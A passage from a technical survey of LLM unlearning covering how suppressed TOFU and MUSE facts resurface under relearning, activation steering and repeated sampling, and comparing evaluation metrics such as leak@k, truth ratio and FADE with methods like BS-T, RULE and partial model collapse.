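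Training on the questions with the same structure restored more of the forgotten names than training on the questions about the same authors, under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same-structure questions restored names within a few updates. Training on the questions about the same authors restored none, even though only those questions contain the authors' names.

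Yoon and colleagues explain the result by looking at which tokens unlearning had suppressed. A typical answer starts with "The full name of the fictitious author", repeats the birthplace and birth date from the question, and only then gives the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Unlearning reduced the likelihood of the standard phrasing more than that of the name, so it had mainly blocked the ordinary steps in the tree of answers that lead to the name. Training on other authors' names made those steps likely again, and the forgotten name still followed them.

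As a remedy, they had GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions with varied structures before unlearning. Unlearning then suppressed the phrasing and the names about equally, and after 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same further training no longer revived any names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so it lost less of its other knowledge. Its average score on the retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rewriting, though both are low.

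TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so the effect may be weaker for facts learned from ordinary documents. The measure of structure is also crude, because it counts the character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other and so reflects shared words as well as shared grammar.

### Does unlearning suppress forms or facts?

Forgetting in English lowered a model's Turkish score by 55 points, so unlearning does more than suppress particular strings. But it doesn't remove the fact either, since a probability of 0.955 remained after a change of script. To look for an explanation between these two, Xiang and colleagues compared their models' internal activity for the same question before and after unlearning, layer by layer. The early and middle layers, where different languages have similar activity for the same question, had hardly changed. The differences were mostly in the late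 layers, where the model turns its internal state into words of a particular language.

The researchers then tried to reverse the change without training the unlearned model further. They had a second copy of the original model unlearn a different group of authors and recorded how its activity on English questions differed from the original's. They then subtracted that difference from the first unlearned model's activity in a few layers as it answered questions. This restored about half of the lost score on the forgotten authors in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. It also restored part of the score in the other four languages, although the difference was recorded only in English. Random changes of the same size restored much less.

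The recorded difference contained nothing about the forgotten authors, so the recovered answers must have come from the model's weights. The percentages are upper limits, because the researchers tuned the strength of the correction on the forgotten questions. Their main unlearning method trained the model to reply "I don't know", which might be easier to undo than other kinds, but they found the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO. In these models, unlearning had added a general tendency to withhold answers, which affected some routes to the answers much more than others and left many of the facts in place.

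## How can forgetting be measured when one fact has many answers?

Comparing the wording of a model's output with one reference answer can count a wrong answer as remembering the fact and miss a correct one. If the reference answer is "She writes in Portuguese", the wrong reply "She writes in Spanish" matches three of its four words. The reply "The language of Camões" reveals the fact but matches none of them. A test of forgetting therefore has to grade meaning and check more than one answer per question.

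### Scores based on one reference answer

Four scores appear in many studies. In the table, P(y) is the probability a model assigns to an answer y given the question, m is the number of tokens in y, and a is the reference answer.

| Score | Formula | Value if the model remembers the answer fully |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(a)^(1/m) | Near 1 |
| ROUGE-L recall | Words in the longest shared series ÷ words in a | 1 |
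| Truth ratio | Average of P(w)^(1/m) over wrong answers w ÷ P(a′)^(1/m) for a paraphrase a′ | Near 0 |
| Extraction strength | 1 − k/m | 1 |

The probability score is an average per token, so a 20-token answer that scores 0.5 has an actual probability of about one in a million. ROUGE-L compares the model's greedy answer with the reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the number of words in the reference answer.

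Maini and colleagues introduced the truth ratio with TOFU. Fine-tuning makes the exact reference answer unusually likely, so they had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of it and five wrong answers in the same format. The ratio divides the wrong answers' average probability by the paraphrase's. If the paraphrase "Velt's books are in Portuguese" has a per-token probability of 0.6, and five versions that name other languages average 0.3, the truth ratio is 0.5. If unlearning brings all six probabilities to 0.2, it rises to 1. Other researchers use the same name for different formulas. Li and colleagues subtract the ratio from 1, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) divides the right answer's probability by the sum of the right and wrong ones. A model with no preference between right and wrong answers scores 1 under the original formula, 0 under Li and colleagues'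 version and 0.5 under the third.

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) adopted extraction strength from research on memorised training data. The tester finds the smallest number of tokens, k, from the start of the reference answer that the model needs to complete the rest exactly under greedy decoding. If "She writes in Portuguese" has four tokens and the model completes it only after "She writes in", the extraction strength is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Yüce and colleagues point out that one wrong token near the end reduces the score to zero. A model that always ends the sentence with an exclamation mark instead of a full stop would score zero, even though it names the language every time.

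In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores detect knowledge. They trained 30 models on data containing TOFU's forget-set facts, in formats such as biographies and paraphrases, and 30 on similar data without those facts. For each score, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen model trained on the facts would score higher than one trained without them. A useless score would give 0.5. ROUGE reached 0.79, probability 0.82, extraction strength 0.92 and the truth ratio 0.95.

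None of those 60 models had gone through unlearning, so none had learned to avoid the reference answers. The truth ratio did less well on models that had gone through unlearning. Dorna and colleagues took models that counted as unlearned by their truth ratio and trained them on the forget set again. These models' scores recovered roughly twice as fast as the retrained model's, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there.

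### Leaks that score low and wrong answers that score high

Li and colleagues' NPO model, which answered "She mainly writes in English" when asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, shows how a leak can pass all the TOFU tests. Its scores for that question were:

| Score | Before unlearning | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Truth ratio (subtracted from 1) | 0.63 | 0.34 |

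At a probability of 0.06 per token, the model would practically never produce the longer reference answer, which also mentions a global audience. But the probability score covers only that sentence. ROUGE-L is low because the new answer shares only "writes", "in" and "English" with the 13-word reference answer, and most of the other ten words have nothing to do with the fact.

In another example, a model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always" after gradient ascent. It scored zero on all three measures, the best possible result for forgetting.

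A wrong answer can just as easily score high. *Leak@k* gives the example of a model that was asked which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes. The right answer is historical fiction, but the model answered fantasy in nearly the same words as the reference answer and got a ROUGE-L of 0.8. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two sentences, was 0.83. No ROUGE-L threshold can classify both examples correctly, since the leak scores 0.20 and the wrong answer 0.8.

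The choice of reference answer can also change how well a whole model appears to have forgotten. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make a model forget two TOFU authors. TOFU's forget quality, which compares the model's truth ratios with those of the retrained model, improved from a p-value of about 10⁻²¹ to about 10⁻⁵, which is still a failure but looks like substantial progress. But the model repeated original answers word for word, and its forget quality was far worse when the researchers calculated it from the original answers instead of the paraphrases.

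Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found the reverse problem, in which tests on the original wordings missed knowledge that showed up on paraphrases. They taught small models invented facts, made 820 unlearned versions with several methods, and compared them with retrained models. Some versions closely matched the retrained model on the wordings used in training. But on new paraphrases of the forgotten facts, their loss was on average 2.82 lower than for facts they had never learned, which means they gave the paraphrases about 17 times the probability. Among versions made with gradient ascent, NPO and another method that trains on fixed wordings, between 77% and 87% failed a test based on new paraphrases.

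### Entailment models and judges

Entailment classifiers and language-model judges score an answer by its meaning. *Leak@k* uses an entailment classifier that scores a response 1 if it implies the reference answer and 0 otherwise. As an alternative, it uses GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which outputs YES or NO depending on whether the response conveys the essential information. Both methods correctly reject the fantasy answer.

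Grading free-text answers can also catch leaks that multiple-choice tests miss. On one WMDP question, a model unlearned with RMU picked the wrong option and then gave part of the right answer in its explanation.

TOFU's reference answers are full sentences with several details, so strict entailment is a demanding test. "She mainly writes in English" does not imply anything about a global audience, so a strict classifier would not count it as a leak. In practice the classifier is sometimes lenient, and it accepted an answer about an author's leadership books that left out the reference answer's mention of organisational effectiveness. But it probably still misses many leaks. Yüce and colleagues measured an extraction strength of 0.706 for a Llama 3.2 1B model trained on all of TOFU, so on average the model needed less than a third of an answer to complete the rest word for word. In *Leak@k*'s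 test of the same kind of model, the entailment score counted only 34% of greedy answers as leaks.

Large language models make better judges. Yüce and colleagues checked theirs against human ratings, but they still call the method imperfect and say its results may depend on which model is the judge.

A judge's small error rate matters more when a tester samples many answers. If a judge wrongly reports a leak in 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one leak among 128 harmless answers 72% of the time. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, this happens 12% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a judge that misclassifies one answer will probably misclassify others like it. Fewer questions will then have false alarms, but each affected question will have more of them.

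### Upper limits on the chance of a leak

Even a perfect judge would miss leaks if it were given only greedy answers. Scholten and colleagues therefore draw n independent answers to a prompt, score how much each one reveals, and calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next answer leaks. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, 1 − α, for any distribution of the model's answers.

For yes-or-no scores they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard limit for proportions. If S of the n answers leak, the bound is the leak probability p at which S or fewer leaks would have a probability of only α. In their notation it is a quantile of the beta distribution:

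M_bin = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

If none of the answers leak, this simplifies. The chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it equal to α gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If none of 1,024 sampled answers leaks the fact, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/1024), or about 0.29%. A model with exactly that leak probability would leak at least once in 1,000 further samples about 95% of the time, so a clean test gives little assurance against someone who can ask a thousand times. Showing with the same confidence that a model leaks less than once in a million answers would require about three million samples without a leak.

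Scores such as ROUGE-L fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For these, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that an answer scores above some threshold x:

M_gen(x) = 1 − Fₙ(x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Fₙ(x) is the share of sampled answers that score at most x. The last term is a safety margin, which comes from a theorem on how far a sample's distribution can differ from the true one. The margin makes the bound valid for every threshold at once, but it also sets a minimum for the bound. With 1,024 samples and 95% confidence, that minimum is 3.8%, even if every sampled answer scores at most x. Lowering it to 0.29% would take about 175,000 samples.

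Scholten and colleagues applied the binomial bound to a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the books, but the bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The bound is always higher than the observed leak rate, so the model may have leaked in less than 10% of its answers to some of those questions. With 1,024 samples per question, the number they used in their TOFU tests, a bound above 10% would require leaks in at least about 8% of the answers. A keyword can also appear in an answer by chance, and the test had no retrained model for comparison.

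In the TOFU tests, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to a single question and compared pairs of unlearned models whose greedy answers had the same ROUGE-L score. The scores of the sampled answers differed considerably between the two models in each pair.

Each bound covers one prompt under one set of sampling settings, and is valid only if the score detects leaks without error. Even then, it has a probability α of being too low. For TOFU's 400 questions covering 20 authors, about 20 of the bounds could be too low if each has 95% confidence. For all 400 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, the bound for a question without detected leaks must rise from 0.29% to about 0.87%.

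### The most revealing of k answers

Scholten and colleagues' bounds apply to the next answer, but someone trying to extract a fact can keep asking and needs to succeed only once. *Leak@k* therefore scores a question by the most revealing of k sampled answers. If S₁ to S_k are the scores of the answers, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

where E is the expected value over repeated sampling. With yes-or-no scores and a leak probability of p per answer, this is the chance of at least one leak:

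leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A leak probability of 1% gives a leak@1 of 0.01 and a leak@128 of 0.72.

The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw k answers and take the highest score. That is correct on average but noisy. *Leak@k* draws a larger number n and averages the result over every group of k answers that it contains. If c of the n answers leak, there are C(n − c, k) groups without a leak among C(n, k) groups in total, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate is

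1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Since the n answers are independent, any group of k contains no leaks with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the groups leaves that expected value unchanged but removes the noise from picking one group.

Inserting the observed rate c/n into the formula for leak@k gives estimates that are too low on average. With 2 leaks among 200 answers and k = 128, it gives 0.72, while the unbiased estimate is 0.87.

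For scores between 0 and 1, the researchers sort them from lowest to highest, s₁ to sₙ, set s₀ to zero, and calculate

Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) × (1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)), over j from 1 to n

Each term is one step up in score, multiplied by the chance that at least one of k answers reaches that level.

The estimate for a single question is still rough when k is close to n. For k = 128 and n = 200, it jumps from 0 with no leaks to 0.64 with one. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces this noise. When the researchers repeated the measurement 25 times on one model, the standard deviation was about 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.007 at k = 128. These figures include only variation from sampling, not variation between training runs.

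For the TOFU test, the researchers used Llama 3.2 1B and drew 200 answers to each of the 400 questions about the 20 authors to be forgotten. They repeated the test with temperature and top-p values from 0 to 1. The table shows entailment scores with both set to 1, which samples from the model's full distribution. BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that ranks the goals of forgetting and retention instead of adding their losses, and it is unrelated to the BLUR benchmark. LoUK is a method designed to take fewer resources to train.

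| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |

Judged by one answer per question, NPO seems to have made the model forget a fair amount. But with 128 answers per question, the model gives at least one leaking answer to about three-quarters of the questions. The paper's own method, which trains on leaks sampled from the model, keeps that share below 5%.

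The researchers say that methods mostly keep their ranking as k, the number of answers sampled per question, grows. LoUK is an exception, leaking less than half as often as BLUR-NPO at k = 1 but more often at k = 128. Its leaks must be spread over more questions, each with a small probability of leaking, while BLUR-NPO's are concentrated in fewer questions that leak often. Someone worried about repeated attempts would therefore choose the wrong method if they tested only one answer per question.

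Average scores can hide such differences. The NPO model leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers, but these averages are close only because two opposite changes almost cancelled out. With sampling, 10.7% of answers leaked on questions that had been safe under greedy decoding, and only 62.4% leaked on questions that had not been safe.

### Top-p and temperature

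Leakage on TOFU depended more on top-p than on temperature. With top-p at 0.2, it stayed nearly constant as k grew, even at a temperature of 1. With top-p at 1, it rose with k even at a temperature of 0.2.

The reason is that a top-p of 0.2 is almost the same as greedy decoding. It keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2. In the earlier example, with "Porto" at 0.6, "Madrid" at 0.3 and "Lis" at 0.1, only "Porto" remains. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers "Porto" to 0.47, which is still high enough to exclude the others, so "Lis" never appears no matter how many answers a tester draws.

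A low temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but doesn't rule them out. At a temperature of 0.2 with top-p at 1, "Lis" has a probability of about 0.0001, so the chance of it appearing at least once in 128 samples is less than 2%. Leaks are much more likely when the token that reveals the fact is nearly as probable as the top alternative. If their probabilities are 0.30 and 0.35 before temperature is applied, the revealing token is still almost half as likely as the alternative at a temperature of 0.2.

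One question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv in 1930, and the correct answer is Moshe Ben-David. With both sampling settings at 0.2, the most revealing of the NPO model's 128 answers gave the name Amos Golan, as did the retrained model. When top-p was raised to 1, one of the NPO model's answers gave the correct name.

Temperature also affects leakage. With top-p at 1, leakage on TOFU was higher at a temperature of 1 than at 0.2, and on MUSE's news articles both temperature and top-p had a clear effect. Top-p seems more important partly because the lowest value tested for each setting, 0.2, removes almost all randomness as a top-p value but not as a temperature.

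### Why a model that never saw the facts scores 0.622

The retrained model's training data included nothing about the 20 authors, yet at k = 128 it gives an apparently correct answer to 62% of the questions about them. Its score must come from guesses, questions that give away the answer, and errors by the entailment model, rather than from memorized facts in the forget set.

A model can guess many possible answers in 128 attempts. If it gives the right occupation a probability of only 2%, it will name that occupation at least once 92% of the time. Cho and colleagues listed a retrained model's guesses about the occupation of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. Its ten most likely answers were ordinary jobs, ranging from "a professional videographer", with a probability of about 0.30, to "an accountant", with about 0.02. Any TOFU question with a short list of plausible answers allows the same kind of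 guessing.

The way Maini and colleagues made TOFU also makes its answers easier to guess. They had GPT-4 invent names to suit each author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, and book titles to suit the genre. A name is therefore a clue to a birthplace, and a title to a genre. In the Tel Aviv example, BLUR-NPO's model produced "Yitzhak Ben-David" under one setting and "Yossi Ben-David" under another. Both have the right surname, which could be a trace of the forgotten answer or just a common Israeli surname.

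Some questions practically contain their answers. For example, one asks how Hsiao Yun-Hwa classifies "themselves" in terms of gender identity, and a model can infer the reference answer, that she is part of the LGBTQ+ community, from the wording. Yang and Yeung found that a retrained model had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on TOFU's forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on new questions and answers. Part of that gap probably comes from TOFU's sentence patterns, which the retrained model knows from the other 180 authors, rather than from the facts themselves.

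Judging errors also raise the retrained model's score, because a question counts as a leak if even one of its 128 answers is wrongly marked correct. The 0.622 can't be divided among these causes unless someone checks the supposed leaks by hand. The scores do show that the model can guess the answers to some questions easily but fails on others even after 128 attempts. If every question had the model's average success rate of 16.9% per answer, practically all of them would get a correct answer within that many attempts.

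News articles have the same problem. One MUSE question is about the new number of a Polish bus route, which changed from 666 to 669. The retrained model produced "669" in one of 64 answers. A model that kept the first two digits and chose the last at random would produce the right number at least once in 64 attempts 99.9% of the time. The retrained model's training data might also have included an article about the route that was outside the forget set.

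A raw leak@k score is therefore hard to interpret without the retrained model's score. Residual access, R, the measure from the 174-language study, uses that score as a baseline and also works for leak@k. For NPO, R is (0.206 − 0.169) / (0.288 − 0.169), or 0.31, at k = 1 and 0.47 at k = 128. So NPO removed about 69% of the excess over guessing when measured with one answer, but only 53% when measured with 128. For gradient difference, R is 0.77 at k = 1 and 0.81 at k = 128. R is negative for LoUK and BLUR-NPO because they also suppress correct answers that a model could guess without having seen the facts.

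Even if an unlearned model has the same average score as a retrained model, the two may behave differently. The unlearned model could still reproduce some facts perfectly but miss others that the retrained model would guess correctly. Evaluators therefore have to compare the models question by question, preferably over all the answers each model gives.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

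Cho and colleagues' measure, FADE, compares the two models' full distributions of answers to each question. With r for the retrained model and u for the unlearned one, it is

FADE = E_r[log(P_r / P_u)] + E_u[log(P_u / P_r)]

The first expected value is over answers sampled from the retrained model, and the second over answers sampled from the unlearned model. FADE is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. It rises if the unlearned model gives low probability to answers that the retrained model is likely to give, or if it gives answers that the retrained model would rarely give.

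Suppose a retrained model guesses that Mara Velt writes in Portuguese with probability 0.20, in Spanish with 0.50 and in some other language with 0.30. If the original model's probabilities are 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, the formula gives a distance of 1.66. Cutting Portuguese to 0.02 and letting the other answers grow in proportion reduces the distance only to 0.45, because a model without the fact would still guess Portuguese with probability 0.20.

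Cho and colleagues estimate FADE from 100 answers per question, drawn without temperature or top-p adjustment. They tested five unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B with 2, 10 or 20 TOFU authors to forget. As a baseline, they measured the distance between retrained models that differed only in the random choices made during training. No unlearned model came close to this baseline. NPO and DPO levelled off far above it, while gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away as training continued. A fifth method had nearly perfect forget quality with 20 authors, but its most common answer to the question about the father's occupation was "the" repeated over and over.

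A model can have a large FADE without leaking the forgotten fact. Gibberish and refusals reveal nothing, yet they are far from a retrained model's plausible guesses. FADE also compares token sequences rather than meanings, so it would treat a model that answered "Probably a dermatologist" as different from one that answered "Her father is a dermatologist", even though both make the same guess. Grouping answers by meaning before applying the formula would avoid this, but it would require a judge.

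Retrained models also differ from one another. In Cho and colleagues' list of occupations, one retrained model gave "a dietitian" a probability about 1,300 times as high as another did. Yang and Yeung rebuilt their retrained models several times and found that, in a typical model family, the loss differed by up to about 0.93 for nine facts in ten. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore uses the distribution of possible retrained models as its standard instead of a single model.

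Some distributional comparisons cover less than FADE does. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compares the distribution of truth ratios across TOFU questions in an unlearned model and a retrained one. SimNPO had a divergence of 0.268, and the paper's own method, EASE, had 0.016. But each question's truth ratio still depends on one paraphrase and a few wrong answers, so a leak in some other wording would not affect it.

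Most deployed models have no retrained version to compare with. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) proposes comparing the unlearned model with the original instead, using their confidence in the key tokens of each answer. The method measures the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of confidence on the forget set, then corrects for the shift on text neither model was trained on.

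Yang and Yeung compare forgotten facts with similar facts that the model never learned, using new paraphrases of both. A model fails the test if it assigns significantly higher probability to the forgotten facts. Across 45 combinations of model and training run, every original model failed and 44 of the 45 retrained models passed. On TOFU, however, every unlearned model failed. The retrained model can predict so much of TOFU's forgotten answers that even complete forgetting would not make them look like unknown facts.

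Their test can also be fooled. They took models that still had all their knowledge and subtracted 10 from the logits of the tokens in the answers meant to be forgotten. In 12 of the 45 cases, these models passed this test and every other check that relied only on the models' outputs.

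## Can a model be trained against its own rewordings?

Nobody can list every wording of a fact in advance, but an engineer can sample the model's answers to find the wordings that hold most of the fact's remaining probability. Suppose training has suppressed "Portuguese" as the answer to a question about Mara Velt's language, and the probability of "She writes in Portuguese" has risen to 0.25. A sample of 20 answers will almost certainly include that sentence, and the engineer can then train against it too. The most likely wordings turn up first, and the squeezing effect strengthens those most.

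### Suppressing the likeliest tokens

BS-T, a method from Li and colleagues, applies this idea to single tokens. (BS stands for bootstrapping, here the reuse of a model's own predictions as training data.) It works through each reference answer one position at a time:

1. The model reads the question and the answer so far, and gives each token v a probability p_v.
2. The k most probable tokens form a set with a total probability of S. Each has a share q_v = p_v / S.
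3. BS-T gives each token a weight t_v. The weight is λ × q_v for tokens in the set and zero for the rest, and the reference token gets an extra 1 − λ.
4. Training lowers the weighted sum L = Σ t_v × log p_v.

With λ = 0, only the reference token counts, and BS-T is the same as gradient ascent. A higher λ moves some of the weight to the likely alternatives, which is meant to lower their probability too.

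Whether they go down depends on S. Training treats the weights as constants, so the derivative of L with respect to a token's logit is t_v − p_v, and one step changes that logit by η × (p_v − t_v). For every token except the reference token, this means:

- inside the set, the logit changes by η × p_v × (1 − λ/S);
- outside the set, it rises by η × p_v.

A likely alternative's logit therefore falls only if λ is greater than S, the total probability of the top k tokens. For their largest TOFU model, Li and colleagues chose λ = 0.2 and k = 10. If the top ten tokens have a total probability of 0.95, the factor 1 − λ/S is 0.79, so a synonym's logit still rises, about a fifth more slowly than under gradient ascent. The highest λ they tried, 0.6, would push synonyms down only where the top tokens' total probability is below 0.6.

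Raising λ doesn't solve the problem. If the set holds all the probability, every logit moves 1 − λ times as far as under gradient ascent, so a larger λ weakens the update without changing its direction, and at λ = 1 the logits don't move. Li and colleagues conclude from their analysis that BS-T pushes down the reference token and its neighbours together, but their printed formulas are for a loss with the opposite sign, which would make the reference token more likely.

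Yet BS-T did better in practice than this algebra suggests. On TOFU, it steadily reduced the probability of the high band of likely answers, which NPO had increased. BS-T also scored 0.63 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.50 for gradient difference, which is equivalent to BS-T with a retain term at λ = 0. One possible reason is that the weights are shared, so training against "Portuguese" in one sentence also makes the word less likely in others. Another is that S can fall below λ once training has flattened the predictions, after which BS-T does push the leading tokens down.

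### Adding sampled answers to the forget set

BS-S, the companion method, works on whole answers. It samples N answers to each forget-set question, adds them to the forget set and splits the loss between the two parts:

L = (1 − λ) × loss on the reference answers + λ × loss on the sampled answers

The loss on each answer can be BS-T, gradient ascent or NPO. Li and colleagues kept sampling new answers as the model changed, but used at most five per question because more did not fit into 80 gigabytes of GPU memory.

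BS-S trains against every sampled answer, whether it is true or false, and this makes the samples less useful than they look. Consider gradient ascent on answers sampled at a temperature of 1. If an answer with probability p is the one sampled, the step lowers its logit by η × (1 − p). If a different answer is sampled, the step raises its logit by η × p. The first case has probability p and the second 1 − p, so the average change is

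η × [−p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p] = 0

The same cancellation occurs in a real model with shared weights, and it is nearly complete when the loss comes from BS-T. A temperature below 1 disrupts the cancellation because the most probable answers are then sampled more often than their probabilities, so training pushes them down. This happens to whichever answer is most probable, so training can suppress "Spanish" as much as "She writes in Portuguese".

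The experiments also suggest that adding sampled answers helps little. On Llama 3.1 8B with 20 authors to forget, it raised the combined score from 0.50 to 0.52 for gradient ascent with a retain term and from 0.63 to 0.64 for BS-T. With NPO, the score stayed at 0.63.

The next table compares the combined scores on TOFU, where higher is better.

| Model | Authors to forget | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained |
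|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

BS-S beat NPO every time, but by only 0.01 to 0.07. The forgetting half of the score is computed from stored answers and paraphrases, without any sampling, so it can't show whether the total probability of the fact fell. Li and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the answers, and they count the higher similarity ratings for BS-T and BS-S as better forgetting, but the instructions given to Gemini contradict themselves, so the ratings are hard to interpret.

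Some individual answers are more convincing. NPO's model still answered the question about Xin Lee Williams's book correctly, but BS-T's model made up the title "The City That Lights Out", and BS-S's made up "The Streetpiece That Split". Neither reveals the real title, though the second is not quite fluent.

On WMDP, where guessing scores 0.25, both methods lowered biosecurity accuracy to 0.26, compared with 0.27 for NPO. The larger gain was in general knowledge, where BS-S scored 0.54 and NPO 0.44, but RMU scored 0.55 with about the same amount of forgetting. These tests are multiple-choice and don't measure whether the model also forgets rewordings.

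In the Harry Potter test from MUSE, the retrained model scored 0.303 for knowledge of the books, SimNPO scored 0.301, and BS-T and BS-S both scored zero. By the retrained model's standard, SimNPO forgot almost exactly the right amount and the other two forgot too much. SimNPO also kept far more of the other knowledge, scoring 0.601 compared with 0.385 for BS-S. Li and colleagues, however, treat the zero scores as complete forgetting and criticise SimNPO for its remaining score.

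### Keeping only the leaks

If the engineer removes the false answers from the sample, the cancellation disappears. Let F be the fact probability, and suppose gradient ascent uses only sampled answers that state the fact. An answer that states it, with probability p, then makes up p/F of the training data, and its average logit change is

η × (p − p/F)

This is negative whenever F is below 1, so every wording of the fact goes down. Every wrong answer goes up by η × p. At F = 0.80, "She writes in Portuguese" falls by about 0.04η and "Spanish" rises by 0.12η.

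*Leak@k* proposes a method with such a filter, Robust Unlearning under LEak@k, or RULE. On TOFU it works as follows:

1. Unlearn the forget set with an ordinary method, such as gradient difference.
2. Sample 20 answers to each forget-set question and 5 to each retain-set question.
3. Use the entailment classifier to find the sampled answers that imply the reference answer.
4. Add those leaks to the forget set, and add the correct answers about other authors to the retain set.
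5. Train for five more passes over the enlarged sets, then return to step 2, for three rounds in total.

For a one-billion-parameter model this took about two hours, half of which went on generating answers. The initial unlearning took ten minutes.

The table gives leak@k for RULE, two methods described below, and three comparison models, all with temperature and top-p set to 1. The retain score is the average share of sampled answers about other authors that the classifier accepted.

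| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.655 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

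RULE leaked less than any other method at every k. Its retain score was higher than the original model's, probably because the model got extra training on correct answers about the retained authors. Combining RULE with NPO, SimNPO or RMU also reduced leakage.

The TOFU test favours RULE, though, because it reuses the training questions and because the same classifier that selected the leaks in training scored the final answers. A leak that the classifier can't recognise would go undetected in both training and testing.

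RULE also has a residual access of −2.2 at k = 128, far below the 0 that would match the retrained model. It has suppressed lucky guesses along with memories, which is fine for keeping an answer out of the output but not for matching a model that never learned it.

The MUSE news articles provide a better test because the training and test questions differ. Their forget set is plain text, so the researchers had GPT-4o write a question and a short answer for each passage, then checked that none of these questions overlapped with the test questions. They started from a model unlearned with BLUR-NPO and sampled 50 answers per question in each round. They counted an answer as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.5.

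RULE lowered the expected score of the most revealing of 128 answers only from 0.79 to 0.68. With a single answer, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.15, and the retain score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The task differs from TOFU in other ways, including a larger model and real articles, so the unfamiliar questions may not explain the whole difference. But the result is what one would expect if most of RULE's suppression were limited to its training prompts.

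### Training on the answers that differ most

Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, reverse the direction of the training. Their method, partial model collapse (PMC), makes harmless answers more likely instead of making leaks less likely. For each forget-set question:

1. Take y, the original model's greedy answer.
2. Sample n answers from the current model, usually between 5 and 20.
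3. Give each answer x a reward r(x) = 1 − ROUGE-L(x, y), which is 1 if x has no words in common with y.
4. Pick the answer with the highest reward. If there is a tie, pick the one drawn first.
5. Train the model to make that answer more likely, together with ordinary training on the retain set, then sample again.

PMC is named after model collapse, the loss of variety in a model trained repeatedly on its own output. If a rare answer is missing from one round's sample, the next model may never produce it, and over many rounds the distribution of answers narrows. PMC tries to cause this collapse only for the forget-set questions.

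Scholten and colleagues prove that the process converges, for a version that picks the answer at random but favours high rewards. From n sampled answers, it chooses answer i with probability

e^(r(xᵢ)/τ) / Σ e^(r(xⱼ)/τ), with the sum over all n answers

where a smaller τ means a stronger preference for high rewards. The theorem says that as the rounds continue, the expected value of e^r approaches e^(r*), where r* is the highest possible reward, and its variance approaches zero. It assumes that:

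- the original model gives some probability to answers with the reward r*;
- no question belongs to both the forget set and the retain set;
- every round finds exactly the best distribution, with no error from finite samples or from the limits of the network.

This can work quickly. Suppose 1% of a model's answers have the highest reward, and each round picks the best of ten. The chance that at least one of the ten has the highest reward is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and this becomes the share of such answers in the next model. The share rises to 63% after the second round and to over 99.99% after the third.

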